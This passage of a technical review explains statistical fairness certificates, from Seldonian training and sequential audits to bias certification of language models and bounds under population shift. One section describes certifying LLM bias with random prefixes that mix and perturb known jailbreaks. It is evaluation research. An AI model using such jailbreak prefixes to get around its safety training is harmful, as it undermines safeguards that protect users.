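The proof holds however step 2 chooses the candidate. A poor search makes "no solution found" more common but cannot raise the probability of returning an unfair model above δ. As with any fairness certificate, though, δ doesn't limit the share of returned models that are unfair.

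The proof fails if a method trains and tests on the same data. A classifier that memorised its training data would make no errors on them and could pass, however much its error rates differed between groups of new people. Thomas and colleagues note that if an algorithm searches a set of models for one with a low enough bound, the probability of choosing an unfair one can be as high as δ times the number of models. With δ = 5%, this limit reaches 100% at 20 models, and most training methods search through infinitely many.

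Rerunning the algorithm with a new random split after a failure causes a similar problem. The new candidate data include people from the old safety data, and the second test is another chance to pass by luck.

Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the safety test, which loosens the bound. In the running example, one-sided Clopper–Pearson limits give a bound of 9.1 points with all 1,200 cases. If the developer used half of them to choose the model and the observed rates stayed the same, the bound would be 12.5 points, above the tolerance of 10. *SNPL* (2025), which concerns decision policies with several goals, avoids the split by using algorithmic stability. It limits how much any one person's data can affect the choice of policy, so that the same data can still support a valid test. In its experiments, this method found acceptable policies more often than other methods with the same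 guarantees.

### Choosing a candidate that is likely to pass

A model whose gap is exactly the tolerance ε has at most a 5% chance of passing a safety test with δ = 5%. A training method that reduces the gap only to ε would therefore nearly always return "no solution found". The candidate's gap must be smaller than ε by an amount that depends on the width of the bound in the safety test.

Candidate selection estimates the upper bound on the gap that the safety test would compute for each model. It takes the gap in the candidate data and adds the safety test's margin, calculated from the number of cases in the safety data. Thomas and colleagues double this margin in their t-based algorithm because the search favours models whose gap in the candidate data is small by luck. The safety test doesn't need this correction because its data was not used in the search.

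Their regression algorithm uses 20% of the data to choose a candidate model and 80% to test it. It scores a model by its mean squared error if the predicted bound is at most the tolerance ε. Otherwise, the score is a number worse than any possible squared error, plus the amount by which the predicted bound exceeds ε. If no model seems likely to pass, the search therefore proposes the one that comes closest.

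Because the search optimizes for accuracy first, it tends to select models with gaps only slightly below ε when data are plentiful. A user who wants a smaller gap can add a gap penalty to the score. A badly chosen penalty may make the model less accurate or cause more failed tests, but the guarantee still holds.

### From a typed constraint to a bound

The user should be able to choose the fairness measure without knowing its value for any model. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues (2023), in *Seldonian Toolkit*, describe software in which the user writes a limit on the difference in positive prediction rates as

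abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0

The software breaks this expression down into the two rates, computes a confidence interval for each, and combines the intervals with interval arithmetic to bound the whole expression. Suppose the intervals are 38% to 46% for men and 33% to 42% for women. The difference then lies between −4 and 13 points, its absolute value between 0 and 13, and the whole expression between −15 and −2. The model passes because the upper limit is below zero.

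RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm from 2019, uses these rules for two quantities x and y with intervals from L to U:

| Expression | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | L_x + L_y | U_x + U_y |
| x − y | L_x − U_y | U_x − L_y |
| x · y | smallest product of two ends | largest product of two ends |
| larger of x and y | larger of L_x and L_y | larger of U_x and U_y |
| 1/x, if x is positive | 1/U_x | 1/L_x |
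| absolute value of x | 0 if the interval contains 0, otherwise the end nearer 0 | the end further from 0 |

The same rules cover ratios. UMass' *AI Safety*, a website by the Seldonian researchers, gives the example of requiring each sex's false negative rate to be less than 1.1 times the other's. If the confidence interval for a group's rate includes zero, the rate's reciprocal has no finite upper limit, so no model can pass.

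RobinHood divides δ equally among the rates in the expression. In its pseudocode, each end of a rate's interval gets the rate's full share, so with two rates the four ends could fail with a total probability of 2δ. This is harmless for a gap, because only two of those ends can make the upper bound too low, but it may matter for other expressions. For r(1 − r), interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of U(1 − L), which depends on both ends of r's interval, L and U, and could fail with probability up to 2δ.

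### Hoeffding or Student's t

Most of these systems let the user choose between Hoeffding's inequality and Student's t. For m values with sample standard deviation s, the t method gives the upper bound

mean + t · s/√m

where t is slightly larger than the corresponding number of standard errors for a normal distribution. The bound is exact only if the average is normally distributed. For large samples this is approximately true, by the central limit theorem. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee depends on such an approximation.

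They concede that Hoeffding's inequality can require an impractical amount of data. In the running example, RobinHood's formulas give a bound of 15.9 points with Hoeffding's inequality and 8.4 points with Student's t. If the tolerance were 10 points, the same candidate would pass with Student's t but lead to "no solution found" with Hoeffding's inequality.

Thomas and colleagues defend the t method by pointing out that scientists rely on it even in high-risk medical research. But for yes-or-no outcomes it is nearly the same as the Wald interval and has the same weakness with rare errors. If a small group has no false positives in the safety data, the upper bound on its false positive rate is zero.

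For a plain error rate, a developer can avoid this choice by using Clopper–Pearson limits, which give 9.1 points in the running example, close to the t result. But these limits don't apply to the weighted outcomes that RobinHood and some related methods use.

### Learning from decisions already made

RobinHood uses records of past decisions to choose actions, such as whether to approve a loan. These records include only the outcome of the action taken, so a bank doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

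*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem for effects that appear long after a decision, such as a person's savings two years later. Its algorithm, ELF, returns a new classifier only if a test shows with high confidence that the average later outcome in each chosen group will be at least a stated value, which can be the average under the current classifier.

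ELF estimates outcomes under the new classifier by importance sampling. It multiplies each recorded outcome by

probability of the recorded prediction under the new classifier / its probability under the old one

If the old classifier gave one kind of person a positive prediction half the time and the new one would do so 80% of the time, those people's outcomes get a weight of 1.6 after a positive prediction and 0.4 after a negative one. The weighted average is unbiased if the old classifier had some chance of making every prediction the new one might make, and if a prediction has the same effect whichever classifier makes it. But large weights widen the bounds, because they increase the range in Hoeffding's inequality. If a prediction's probability rises from 5% to 90%, for example, its weight is 18.

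The guarantee also assumes that the world has not changed since the records began. Weber and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption when measuring the outcome takes years. (A related algorithm, Shifty, allows for some changes in the population.)

### Solution rates, violations and accuracy

A synthetic hiring problem by Thomas and colleagues gives the clearest comparison of the two bounds. The task is to predict applicants' aptitude from a noisy score. The two groups are the same size, but group A's average aptitude is 2 units higher than group B's. Even with unlimited data, the best straight-line prediction pulls predictions towards the overall average, so it underrates group A and overrates group B, and their average errors differ by 0.67 units.

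The constraint limited that difference to 0.1, with δ = 5%. The Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a model in more than half of its 200 runs, and it never returned an unfair one. The t version needed about 10,000 and kept its failure rate below 5%. Ordinary regression and regression with a penalty for unfairness always returned a model. With little data, the penalised models were often too unfair even when the penalty was large.

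Meeting the constraint necessarily reduces accuracy in this problem. The most accurate line has a mean squared error of 0.67, while the most accurate line that meets the constraint has an error of 0.91.

Hoag and colleagues found a similar pattern with synthetic house prices, where the constraint required similar accuracy in two zip codes. Their algorithm began to return models at about 1,000 data points and never violated the constraint. Ordinary linear regression had a lower squared error but violated the constraint every time.

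Weber and colleagues tested ELF on data about young people in foster care, with δ = 10% for each of two racial groups. The task was to predict who would have a full-time job after leaving care. Over 500 runs at each sample size, ELF never returned a model that violated either constraint.

| Experiment | Models returned | Unfair models returned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants, Hoeffding | in most runs from about 300,000 people | none | squared error of at least 0.91 for a fair line, 0.67 for ordinary regression |
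| Applicants, Student's t | in most runs from about 10,000 people | in under 5% of runs | as above |
| House prices | from about 1,000 data points | none | larger squared error than ordinary regression |
| Foster care (ELF) | none below 1,000 people; in 91% of runs at 4,096 | none | 83% at 1,000 people, over 90% for other methods; the difference shrinks with more data |

The foster care result is less striking than it appears because the later outcomes were simulated. Each was a weighted sum of the classifier's prediction and random noise, with 90% of the weight on the prediction in the main experiment. Requiring outcomes no worse than before therefore amounted to requiring that neither racial group get fewer positive predictions than under the old classifier. The competing methods always violated this constraint for Black youth, but they enforced other fairness criteria or none. When Weber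 and colleagues reduced the weight on the prediction, ELF needed more data and its accuracy fell as low as 84%, but it still returned no unfair models.

Thomas and colleagues also used real data, from 43,303 Brazilian university students. Three standard methods for predicting grades from entrance exams favoured men over women by 0.27 to 0.28 grade points on average. With this difference limited to 0.05, three versions of the t-based algorithm had differences of 0.01 to 0.03 and slightly larger squared errors. They returned a model in all 43,303 runs, but each run left out only one student, so the runs used almost identical data and are weak evidence of how often the algorithm would succeed on a new sample.

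In a second experiment, with 250 runs at each sample size, models predicted whether a student's average grade would be at least 3.0. The experiment covered five fairness criteria, including demographic parity with a tolerance of 15 points and equalized odds with a tolerance of 35. The Seldonian algorithms' failure rates stayed below 5% throughout. With small samples, these algorithms often returned no model and were sometimes less accurate than the alternatives, but with enough data they came close to the best of them.

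Two well-known fairness methods without such a guarantee, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one criterion, partly because Thomas and colleagues also applied them to criteria they weren't designed for. But with small samples, they often violated the criteria they were designed for too. Most of the Seldonian advantage probably comes from the safety test, which a developer could add to either method. Thomas and colleagues suggest using Fairlearn inside a Seldonian algorithm. Comparing their algorithms with Fairlearn plus a safety test would show how much their candidate selection contributes.

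The amount of data these methods need also depends on the tolerance. RobinHood's loan experiment, which used at most 400 training cases, allowed a difference of 23 points between men's and women's approval rates. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a model with no observed gap needs more than five times as many cases to meet a limit of 10 points as to meet one of 23. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) says that RobinHood may be too conservative and sacrifice too much reward, and that its search, which tries out models without using their internal structure, is hard to apply to large datasets.

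### A bound for models that do not exist yet

Some developers publish a representation, a list of numbers summarising each person, image or text, that others use as input to their own classifiers. The developers can't test those classifiers because nobody has built them yet. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm, FRG, to bound the gap in positive predictions between groups for every classifier that uses the representation.

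The method relies on finding the worst possible classifier. Suppose there are two groups, S = 0 and S = 1. The largest gap comes from a classifier that gives a positive prediction exactly when a representation is more common in group 1 than in group 0. In other words, the worst classifier is the best guesser of group membership. Luo and colleagues express this through the covariance between the prediction and the group. If p is group 1's share of the population, then

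Cov(Ŷ, S) = p(1 − p) · [P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)]

Since p is fixed, the classifier with the largest absolute covariance also has the largest gap.

FRG first uses the candidate data to choose a representation that keeps as much useful information as possible while limiting the predicted gap. It then trains an adversary, a model that tries to guess each person's group from the representation. Finally, it runs the adversary on the safety data and computes an upper bound on the adversary's gap. If the adversary guesses "group 1" for 55% of people in group 1 and 48% of people in group 0, the observed gap is 7 points. The experiments use Student's t to compute the upper bound. FRG returns the representation only if this bound is within tolerance.

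The guarantee holds for every later classifier only if the adversary is the best possible one. A trained adversary only approximates this, and a later developer might find a stronger one with a larger gap. The risk is greater when one group is small, because an adversary trained only for accuracy may assign everyone to the larger group and show no gap. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the best possible adversary. They considered theoretical upper bounds that need no adversary but found them too loose to be practical. The guarantee also does not apply if a later classifier uses any information about a person besides the representation.

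Luo and colleagues tested FRG on three datasets, with δ = 10% and 20 training runs for each setting. On one, a census income dataset, the tolerances ranged from 4 to 16 points. FRG stayed within tolerance in at least 90% of runs and returned a representation in at least 90%. Each of six earlier methods either exceeded the tolerance in at least 10% of runs or predicted less accurately. One of them, FARE, also issues high-confidence certificates and stayed within tolerance, but its certified bounds were often several times larger than the tolerance. Twenty runs are too few to confirm that the failure rate is at most 10%, because even with no failures the 95% upper bound would be 13.9%.

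### When the algorithm returns nothing

The smallest group often determines whether a Seldonian algorithm returns a model. Suppose the tolerance for the gap in false positive rates is 10 percentage points, half of each group has a true label of 0, and 80% of the data go to the safety test. With RobinHood's Hoeffding margins and no observed gap, the algorithm needs data on about 3,700 people in total to return a model if the two groups are equal in size, and about 30,000 if one group makes up only 2% of the population.

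One objection is that these methods can harm small groups. When a group's data are scarce, the organisation gets no new model and keeps its current system, which may treat the group worse than the rejected candidate would have. A developer can also get a model more easily by removing the group from the constraint, which leaves its members unprotected.

Thomas and colleagues reply that a shortage of data is no reason to use a method without guarantees. They recommend the framework mainly for improving an existing system, which can stay in place when the algorithm finds no solution. They accept that it may not suit cases where someone has to make a new decision. They also mention a weaker standard, under which the algorithm would return a model unless the data showed with high confidence that it discriminates. But that standard would presume that models are fair, so they would pass most easily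 where a group had the least data.

Their reply is convincing when the constraint compares the new model with the current system. In their diabetes example, a new insulin policy must not increase dangerously low blood sugar, so keeping the old policy meets the requirement. The reply is less convincing when the constraint is a fixed limit on the gap. The current system might have a gap of 25 points, while the test rejects a candidate with an observed gap of 5 because its upper bound of 12 exceeds the limit. The developer would do better to specify beforehand that the new model's gap must be smaller than the current system's, and test that.

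In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), one reviewer suggested that its algorithm, RobinHood, return a random policy instead of nothing. Random decisions satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity, but a bank could not reasonably approve loans at random. Random decisions may also fail to equalise outcomes. One of RobinHood's experiments involved assigning students to one of three maths tutorials, one of which deliberately gave women incorrect instructions. Random assignment would still have given that tutorial to a third of the women.

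"No solution found" also doesn't identify the cause. UMass explains that there may be too little data or that the constraints may be impossible to satisfy together. Proofs for RobinHood and ELF show that the chance of finding no solution falls to zero as the data grow, provided that some model meets the constraint with room to spare and several technical conditions hold. With a Hoeffding bound, the developer can check directly for a shortage of data. If the margin for sampling error alone is larger than ε, no candidate could have passed, and the developer can work out which group needs more cases.

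## Sampling until a decision can be made

When an audit or a training method ends for lack of data, one remedy is to label more people and compute the bound again. But if an auditor used the intervals described so far, recomputed the bound after every new person, and stopped as soon as it fell within the tolerance, false certificates would be much more common than δ allows.

### Why repeated checks break the guarantee

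Suppose an auditor wants to certify that a group's false positive rate is at most 10%, using the exact one-sided 95% upper limit, but the true rate is just above 10%, so any certificate would be false. If the auditor fixes the sample size in advance, the classifier has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the auditor instead checks after every person, the classifier passes if it produces no false positives among the first 29 people, or at most one among the first 46, or at most two among the first 61, and so on.

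| People checked so far | Most false positives that still pass | Chance of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 9.0% |
| 103 | 5 | 12.4% |
| 154 | 9 | 15.0% |

Each check has at most a 5% chance of error, but the risk accumulates over repeated checks. If the auditor keeps checking indefinitely, a false certificate is certain. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an estimate's error eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard errors. An ordinary interval extends a roughly fixed number of standard errors from the estimate, so it eventually misses the true value.

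### Intervals that hold at every sample size

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true rate at once with a stated probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea back to Darling and Robbins in 1967. The two guarantees differ only in where "for every n" stands:

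ordinary interval: for every n, P(L_n ≤ r ≤ U_n) ≥ 1 − δ
confidence sequence: P(L_n ≤ r ≤ U_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

With a confidence sequence, the auditor can stop sampling for any reason, such as a good result or a lack of money, and resume later.

One construction extends the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Let S_n be the number of events among the first n people minus the expected number, nr. Choose a positive number s before sampling begins and define

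M_n = e^(s·S_n − n·s²/8)

M starts at 1. As in Hoeffding's proof, each new person multiplies e^(s·S_n) by a factor whose mean is at most e^(s²/8), and the second term in the exponent cancels this growth. So whatever has happened so far, the expected value of M after the next person is at most its current value. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that such a quantity has a probability of at most δ/2 of ever reaching 2/δ. If we stop when M first reaches 2/δ, its mean is still at most 1, so it can reach that level in at most a fraction δ/2 of cases.

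With probability at least 1 − δ/2, then, M stays below 2/δ forever, which puts a limit on S_n at every sample size. Repeating the argument for estimates that are too low and dividing by n gives an interval around r̂ with half-width

ln(2/δ)/(s·n) + s/8

The auditor can choose s to make this interval as narrow as possible at a planned sample size N. If H is Hoeffding's half-width at N, the formula becomes

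(H/2) · (1 + N/n)

At the planned size, this half-width equals H, so the option to stop early or continue doesn't widen the interval there. The interval is wider than Hoeffding's at every other size, and its half-width never falls below H/2, however many people the auditor adds.

To get an interval that keeps shrinking, Howard and colleagues use a different s for each successive range of sample sizes and divide δ among the ranges. For a yes-or-no outcome, one of their formulas gives

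r̂ ± 0.85 · √([ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)] / n)

The table compares half-widths in percentage points at 97.5% confidence.

| Cases | Hoeffding, fixed sample size | Sequence planned for 200 cases | Sequence that keeps shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 20.8 |
| 200 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 2.2 |

The shrinking sequence is 40% to 50% wider than Hoeffding's interval at these sizes. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only when simplicity is essential. One of their numerical methods produces intervals that stay less than twice as wide as the normal approximation's while the sample grows by a factor of 100,000.

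As with ordinary intervals, an auditor can bound the gap by subtracting one group's lower limit from the other's upper limit. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, the observed gap stays at 2 points and the tolerance is 10 points. Fixed-sample Hoeffding limits would require about 1,150 cases per group, and the shrinking sequence about 2,700. In return for the larger sample, the auditor can issue the certificate earlier if the data are better than expected, or keep sampling if they are worse.

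*Confidence Horizons* (2026) also discusses asymptotic confidence sequences, the counterparts of normal-approximation intervals. These can be narrower, but for certificates they have the same weakness as Wald intervals.

### VeriFair

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) presents VeriFair, a tool that samples until it can decide whether a classifier is fair. It usually draws its samples from a population model, a program that generates random people, so it can draw as many as it needs. It runs the classifier on each sample and checks whether the ratio of the two groups' rates is at least a chosen value, which was 0.85 in most of the experiments.

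VeriFair uses what Bastani and colleagues call an adaptive concentration inequality, which remains valid when the data determine the stopping point. After n draws, the half-width for one rate is

√([0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) ln(24/δ)] / n)

VeriFair then works out how the errors in the two rates affect their ratio. Let a be the estimated rate for the majority group and b the rate for the minority group, each accurate to within t. If a is greater than t, then 1/a is within t/(a(a − t)) of its true value, and the error in the ratio b/a is at most

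t/a + t(b + t)/(a(a − t))

If the estimated rates are 50% and 45%, each accurate to within 1 percentage point, the estimated ratio is 0.90, with an error of at most 0.039. The true ratio is therefore at least 0.861, which is above the 0.85 needed to pass. If the range had included 0.85, VeriFair would have continued sampling.

Bastani and colleagues prove that VeriFair stops with probability 1 unless the majority group's rate is zero or the true ratio exactly equals the limit. It can still take a very long time to stop if the ratio is close to the limit.

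The largest test used a neural network that decides whether a sketch shows a dog. The population model was two more networks, one that generated dog sketches in the style of people from the United States and one that did so in the style of people from elsewhere. The three networks together had about 16 million parameters. Bastani and colleagues report that VeriFair finished in 697 seconds with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰, though their detailed results give 606 seconds and 28,000 sketches.

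VeriFair found the classifier unfair because it recognised foreign dog sketches only about 59% as often as American ones, and the required ratio was 85%. It reached this result quickly because the two ratios were so far apart. When Bastani and colleagues lowered the required ratio to 60%, VeriFair took 84 hours, and at 59% it had not finished after 96 hours.

FairSquare, an earlier tool, uses numerical integration and never gives a wrong answer. On 39 small problems, VeriFair was faster than FairSquare on 30 and finished all of them within 200 seconds, while FairSquare failed to finish four within its limit of 900 seconds. VeriFair used between about 4,800 and 524,000 simulated people per problem.

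### What an error probability of one in ten billion covers

In VeriFair's formula, as in Hoeffding's, the error probability δ appears only inside a logarithm. Estimating two rates to within 1 point takes about 67,000 people per group with a total error probability of 5%, and about 179,000 with 10⁻¹⁰. A sample 2.7 times larger therefore makes the error probability 500 million times smaller. A computer can generate the extra people with little computation, but an auditor who had to label another 112,000 real people per group would probably settle for 5%.

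But the 10⁻¹⁰ covers only the randomness in drawing people from the population model, not the possibility that the model is wrong about real people. Developers usually fit such a model to data, and VeriFair can't reduce errors in the fit by drawing more simulated people.

An example in the paper shows how much this can matter. A classifier offers a job to anyone from one of the top five colleges or with more than five years of experience. In the population model, men average 15 years of experience and women 10, with a standard deviation of 5 for both. Women then get offers 86% as often as men, so the classifier passes a limit of 85%. Suppose the developers estimated women's average experience from 200 real women. The standard error would be about 0.35 years, so the true average could easily be 9.3 instead of 10. The ratio would then be 83%, and the classifier should fail. VeriFair would still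 certify it with near certainty, because it would be sampling from a model in which women average 10 years.

The same concern applies to the dog sketches. If the network that imitates foreign sketches draws worse dogs, the classifier will miss more of them even if it treats real sketches equally.

Bastani and colleagues point out that VeriFair can also run on real people as they arrive. The result would then apply to the population those people came from, but a tiny δ would again be hard to achieve, particularly for error rates, which require true labels.

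### Auditing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, present a different sequential test, which they explain through an imaginary gambler who doubts that a classifier is fair. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. In each round, the auditor takes one new person from each group who meets the relevant condition, such as a true label of 0. Let A_n and B_n be the classifier's predictions for these two people, each 0 or 1. Before seeing them, the gambler chooses a stake λ_n. The gambler's wealth W then changes to

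W_n = W_(n−1) · (1 + λ_n(A_n − B_n))

A positive stake is a bet that group A gets more positive predictions, and a negative stake is a bet that group B does. If the two groups' rates are equal, A_n − B_n averages zero, so no choice of stakes can make the gambler's expected wealth grow. Ville's result then limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence of a gap at the 5% level, no matter how often the auditor checks.

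If the rates differ, a gambler who bets on the right group tends to get richer. The COMPAS false positive rates were 44.8% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. At these rates, the classifier wrongly flags only the black defendant in about 34% of pairs and only the white defendant in about 13%. With a stake of 0.45, the gambler's wealth rises by 45% in the first case, falls by 45% in the second and otherwise stays the same. It would typically reach 20 after about 60 pairs. An ordinary two-sided test needs about 74 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this gap.

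Those 60 pairs assume that the gambler knows the best stake. In practice, Chugg and colleagues use a learning rule that starts with a stake of zero, adjusts it after each pair and keeps it between −0.5 and 0.5. They prove that the average number of pairs needed to detect a gap Δ at level δ grows no faster than

(1/Δ²) · ln(1/(Δ²δ))

A fixed test also needs a sample proportional to 1/Δ², so the sequential test's sample is larger only by a logarithmic factor. The auditor also doesn't need to guess the size of the gap beforehand, as they would when planning a fixed test.

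Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how often chance alone would produce the observed difference. They applied these tests to successive batches of data in two ways. Without a correction for repeated testing, the permutation tests occasionally detected a gap sooner, but only with false positive rates of around 50%. With a correction that halves the allowed error for each new batch, they became slow. Betting kept to its stated error rate and almost always stopped first among methods with the same false positive rate. The gaps were about 3 points in the credit default data and 6 in the health insurance data. (The paper gives a gap of 1.1 for its third dataset, from the US census, which is impossible for a difference between two rates.)

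These experiments show the advantage of betting over fixed tests that an auditor keeps repeating. They do not compare betting with a single fixed test whose sample size suits the true gap, but the COMPAS calculation suggests that the difference between those two would be small.

Like other tests whose null hypothesis is a zero gap, this one can detect unfairness but can't certify fairness. Chugg and colleagues also give a version with a tolerance ε, in which two gamblers each bet that the gap exceeds ε in one direction. If either gambler's wealth reaches 40, the auditor can report a violation at the 5% level. If neither does, the auditor still has no grounds for a certificate.

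Betting can support a certificate if the gamblers bet on fairness instead. Their payoffs would be

1 + λ(ε − (A_n − B_n)) and 1 + λ(ε + (A_n − B_n))

with λ between 0 and 1. If group A's rate exceeds group B's by more than ε, the first gambler's expected wealth cannot grow, and the second is in the same position if group B's rate is too high. The auditor issues the certificate once both have reached 1/δ at some point. An unfair classifier then passes with probability at most δ, since one of the gamblers must have won against the odds. With rates of 10% and 12% and a tolerance of 10 points, gamblers who knew their best stakes would both typically reach 20 within about 190 pairs. That is close to the 190 cases per group that a fixed-sample certificate with 80% power needs under the normal approximation.

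Some sequential audits draw from data that already exist. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes an audit that reveals one case at a time from a fixed held-out pool and stops when the evidence is strong enough to decide whether the classifier is within a tolerance. This saves queries to the company's system, but the audit can end undecided if the pool runs out. The method can also use more detailed outputs than yes-or-no decisions where the company provides them, but the paper warns that such an audit tests a substitute for the fairness criterion, not the criterion itself.

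### Certificates for language models

A language model has no natural population of cases to sample from, because users can type anything. Researchers therefore choose a probability distribution over prompts, sample from it, and compute a confidence interval for how often the model's answers are acceptable.

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, apply this to counterfactual bias, which occurs when a model treats prompts differently because they mention different demographic groups. Each certificate starts with a fixed set of prompts that are identical except for the group. For example, two prompts might ask the model to complete the same sentence about a profession, one for a man and the other for a woman. They add the same random prefix to both prompts, and software judges whether the two answers together show bias. After 50 random prefixes, they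 compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

The prefixes come from three distributions. The first consists of random strings of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The second mixes and alters known jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. The third adds random noise to a jailbreak's numerical representation inside the model, which requires access to the model's internal workings.

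Chaudhary and colleagues issued certificates for 250 sets of prompts about gender and 48 about race. Without a prefix, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers to the gender prompts 99.8% of the time. With the jailbreak mixtures, the lower and upper limits on its rate of unbiased answers averaged 80% and 96%. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the limits averaged 22% and 42%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

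A certificate of this kind covers one set of prompts combined with one distribution of prefixes. It does not apply to other questions, or to ordinary users who never type a jailbreak. The averages also do not form a 95% interval for the model as a whole. Up to 12 or 13 of 250 separate 95% intervals could be expected to miss the true value. With a sample of 50 answers, the lower limit is only 92.9% even if all of them are unbiased.

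Another limitation is that the software agreed with human judgements of bias in only 76% of cases for the gender prompts. The interval therefore estimates how often the software finds no bias, and the rate people would find could lie well outside it. A refusal to answer also usually counts as unbiased.

*Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, shows how easily optional stopping can enter a certificate. The algorithm computed an ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of bias and compared it with a threshold. If the interval contained the threshold, the algorithm drew more prompts, recomputed the interval and repeated the comparison, up to a maximum. The algorithm's description includes no correction for these repeated checks, although the experiments required the interval to clear the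 threshold by a small margin. The 2025 version removes the problem by fixing the sample size at 50. A confidence sequence would also have removed it, while still allowing the algorithm to stop early.

Later work extends the method to other properties. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing prompt distributions. The language represents possible scenarios as a network of items and builds each prompt from a randomly chosen part of the network. It can express the earlier bias certificates as well as new ones. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) bounds the probability that a model answers correctly in precision medicine and general question answering.

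| Property | Distribution the certificate covers | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual bias | random prefixes added to one fixed set of prompts | GPT-4: average limits of 80% and 96% unbiased with jailbreak mixtures |
| Safety over a whole conversation | random paths through a network of related harmful questions | an upper or lower limit on the probability of a harmful conversation |
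| Safe driving advice | generated driving scenes, such as right turns in the rain | Qwen-VL: safe answers at most 10% of the time in that setting |
| Privacy | prompts designed to extract private email information | Qwen-3 (4B): at least a 24% chance of revealing it |
| Reading comprehension | generated questions with natural noise in the prompt | limits on the probability of a correct answer |

Of these, only the bias certificates compare demographic groups. They bound a single rate, the probability that a set of answers shows no bias, rather than the gap between two groups' error rates. To certify a language model that screens job applicants, for example, an auditor would still need separate rates for each group and a sample drawn from real applications or from a distribution that closely resembles them.

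## Bounds for a changed population or uncertain group membership

Every bound so far assumes that the auditor's sample comes from the population the classifier will serve and that each person's group is recorded. Both assumptions often fail. A classifier may stay in use for years while the population changes, and many companies don't know their customers' race.

Suppose group B's 200 cases in the running example come from two areas. The classifier wrongly flagged 8 of 160 people in the city, or 5%, and 16 of 40 in the countryside, or 40%. The group's overall false positive rate is therefore 24 in 200, or 12%. If people from the countryside later make up half of group B's cases instead of a fifth, that rate will rise to 22.5%, even though the rate within each area stays the same. With group A still at 10%, the gap between the groups will grow from 2 percentage points to 12.5. Labelling another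 100,000 people from the old population would only make the estimate of the old rate more precise.

In such an audit, collecting more cases of the same kind reduces sampling error but not error from things the data don't show, such as the future population or people's true groups. Statisticians call a quantity partially identified if even unlimited data of the available kind would narrow it only to a range.

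### Carrying intervals through a worst-case bound

To allow for the error that persists, the auditor states an assumption about what could be different and calculates the largest gap it permits. In the example, the auditor might assume that the countryside will account for between 20% and 50% of group B's cases, and that the error rate within each area will not change. Let θ be the rates the auditor can estimate, here the false positive rates in the city, in the countryside and in group A. Let F(θ) be the largest gap the assumption permits at those rates. At the observed rates, F is 12.5 points.

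The auditor doesn't know θ exactly, so the certified bound has to cover every plausible value:

certified bound = the largest F(θ) over all θ inside the confidence intervals

If every interval contains its true rate, this search includes the true θ. The bound is then at least F at the true θ, which is at least the real gap. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses its true rate is at most δ. That δ does not include the chance that the assumption is wrong.

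F often moves in only one direction as each rate increases, so only one end of each interval matters. Here it rises with both of group B's rates and falls with group A's. The exact upper limits for group B, each with a 1.25% failure probability, are 59% in the countryside and about 10% in the city. With the two areas weighted equally, the group's overall rate could be as high as about 35%. Subtracting group A's lower limit of 8.2% gives a bound of about 26.5 points. With unlimited data the bound would be 12.5 points, so sampling error accounts for the other 14. Sampling error is larger than in the original audit because the new population gives more weight to the countryside, where the auditor has only 40 cases.

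### Shifts in the mix of people

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) adds an allowance for demographic shift to Seldonian training, which returns a model only if it passes a test on held-out data. The paper's Shifty algorithms need no data from the new population. The user names an attribute T whose distribution may change, such as area or race, and gives either the share of the new population with each value of T or a range for each share.

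Shifty assumes that the mix of features, true labels and groups stays the same among people with the same value of the attribute T. T can be the protected group itself, but that case is trivial for gaps in error rates, because a group's error rate doesn't depend on the group's size.

The test gives each case a weight equal to its category's new share of the denominator divided by its old share. In the example, a case from the countryside gets a weight of 50/20, or 2.5, and a case from the city gets 50/80, or 0.625. The weighted average, (16 × 2.5 + 8 × 0.625)/200, is 22.5%, as it should be. Users are more likely to know the new shares q of the whole population than of one denominator, so Shifty converts them:

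weight for category t = P(C | T = t) · q_t / [P(T = t | C) · Σ P(C | T = t′) · q_t′]

C is the condition for being counted in the denominator, such as being in group B with a true label of 0, and the sum runs over all categories t′. If the user gives only ranges, a numerical search finds the permitted shares that give the largest upper bound, and the model must pass at those shares.

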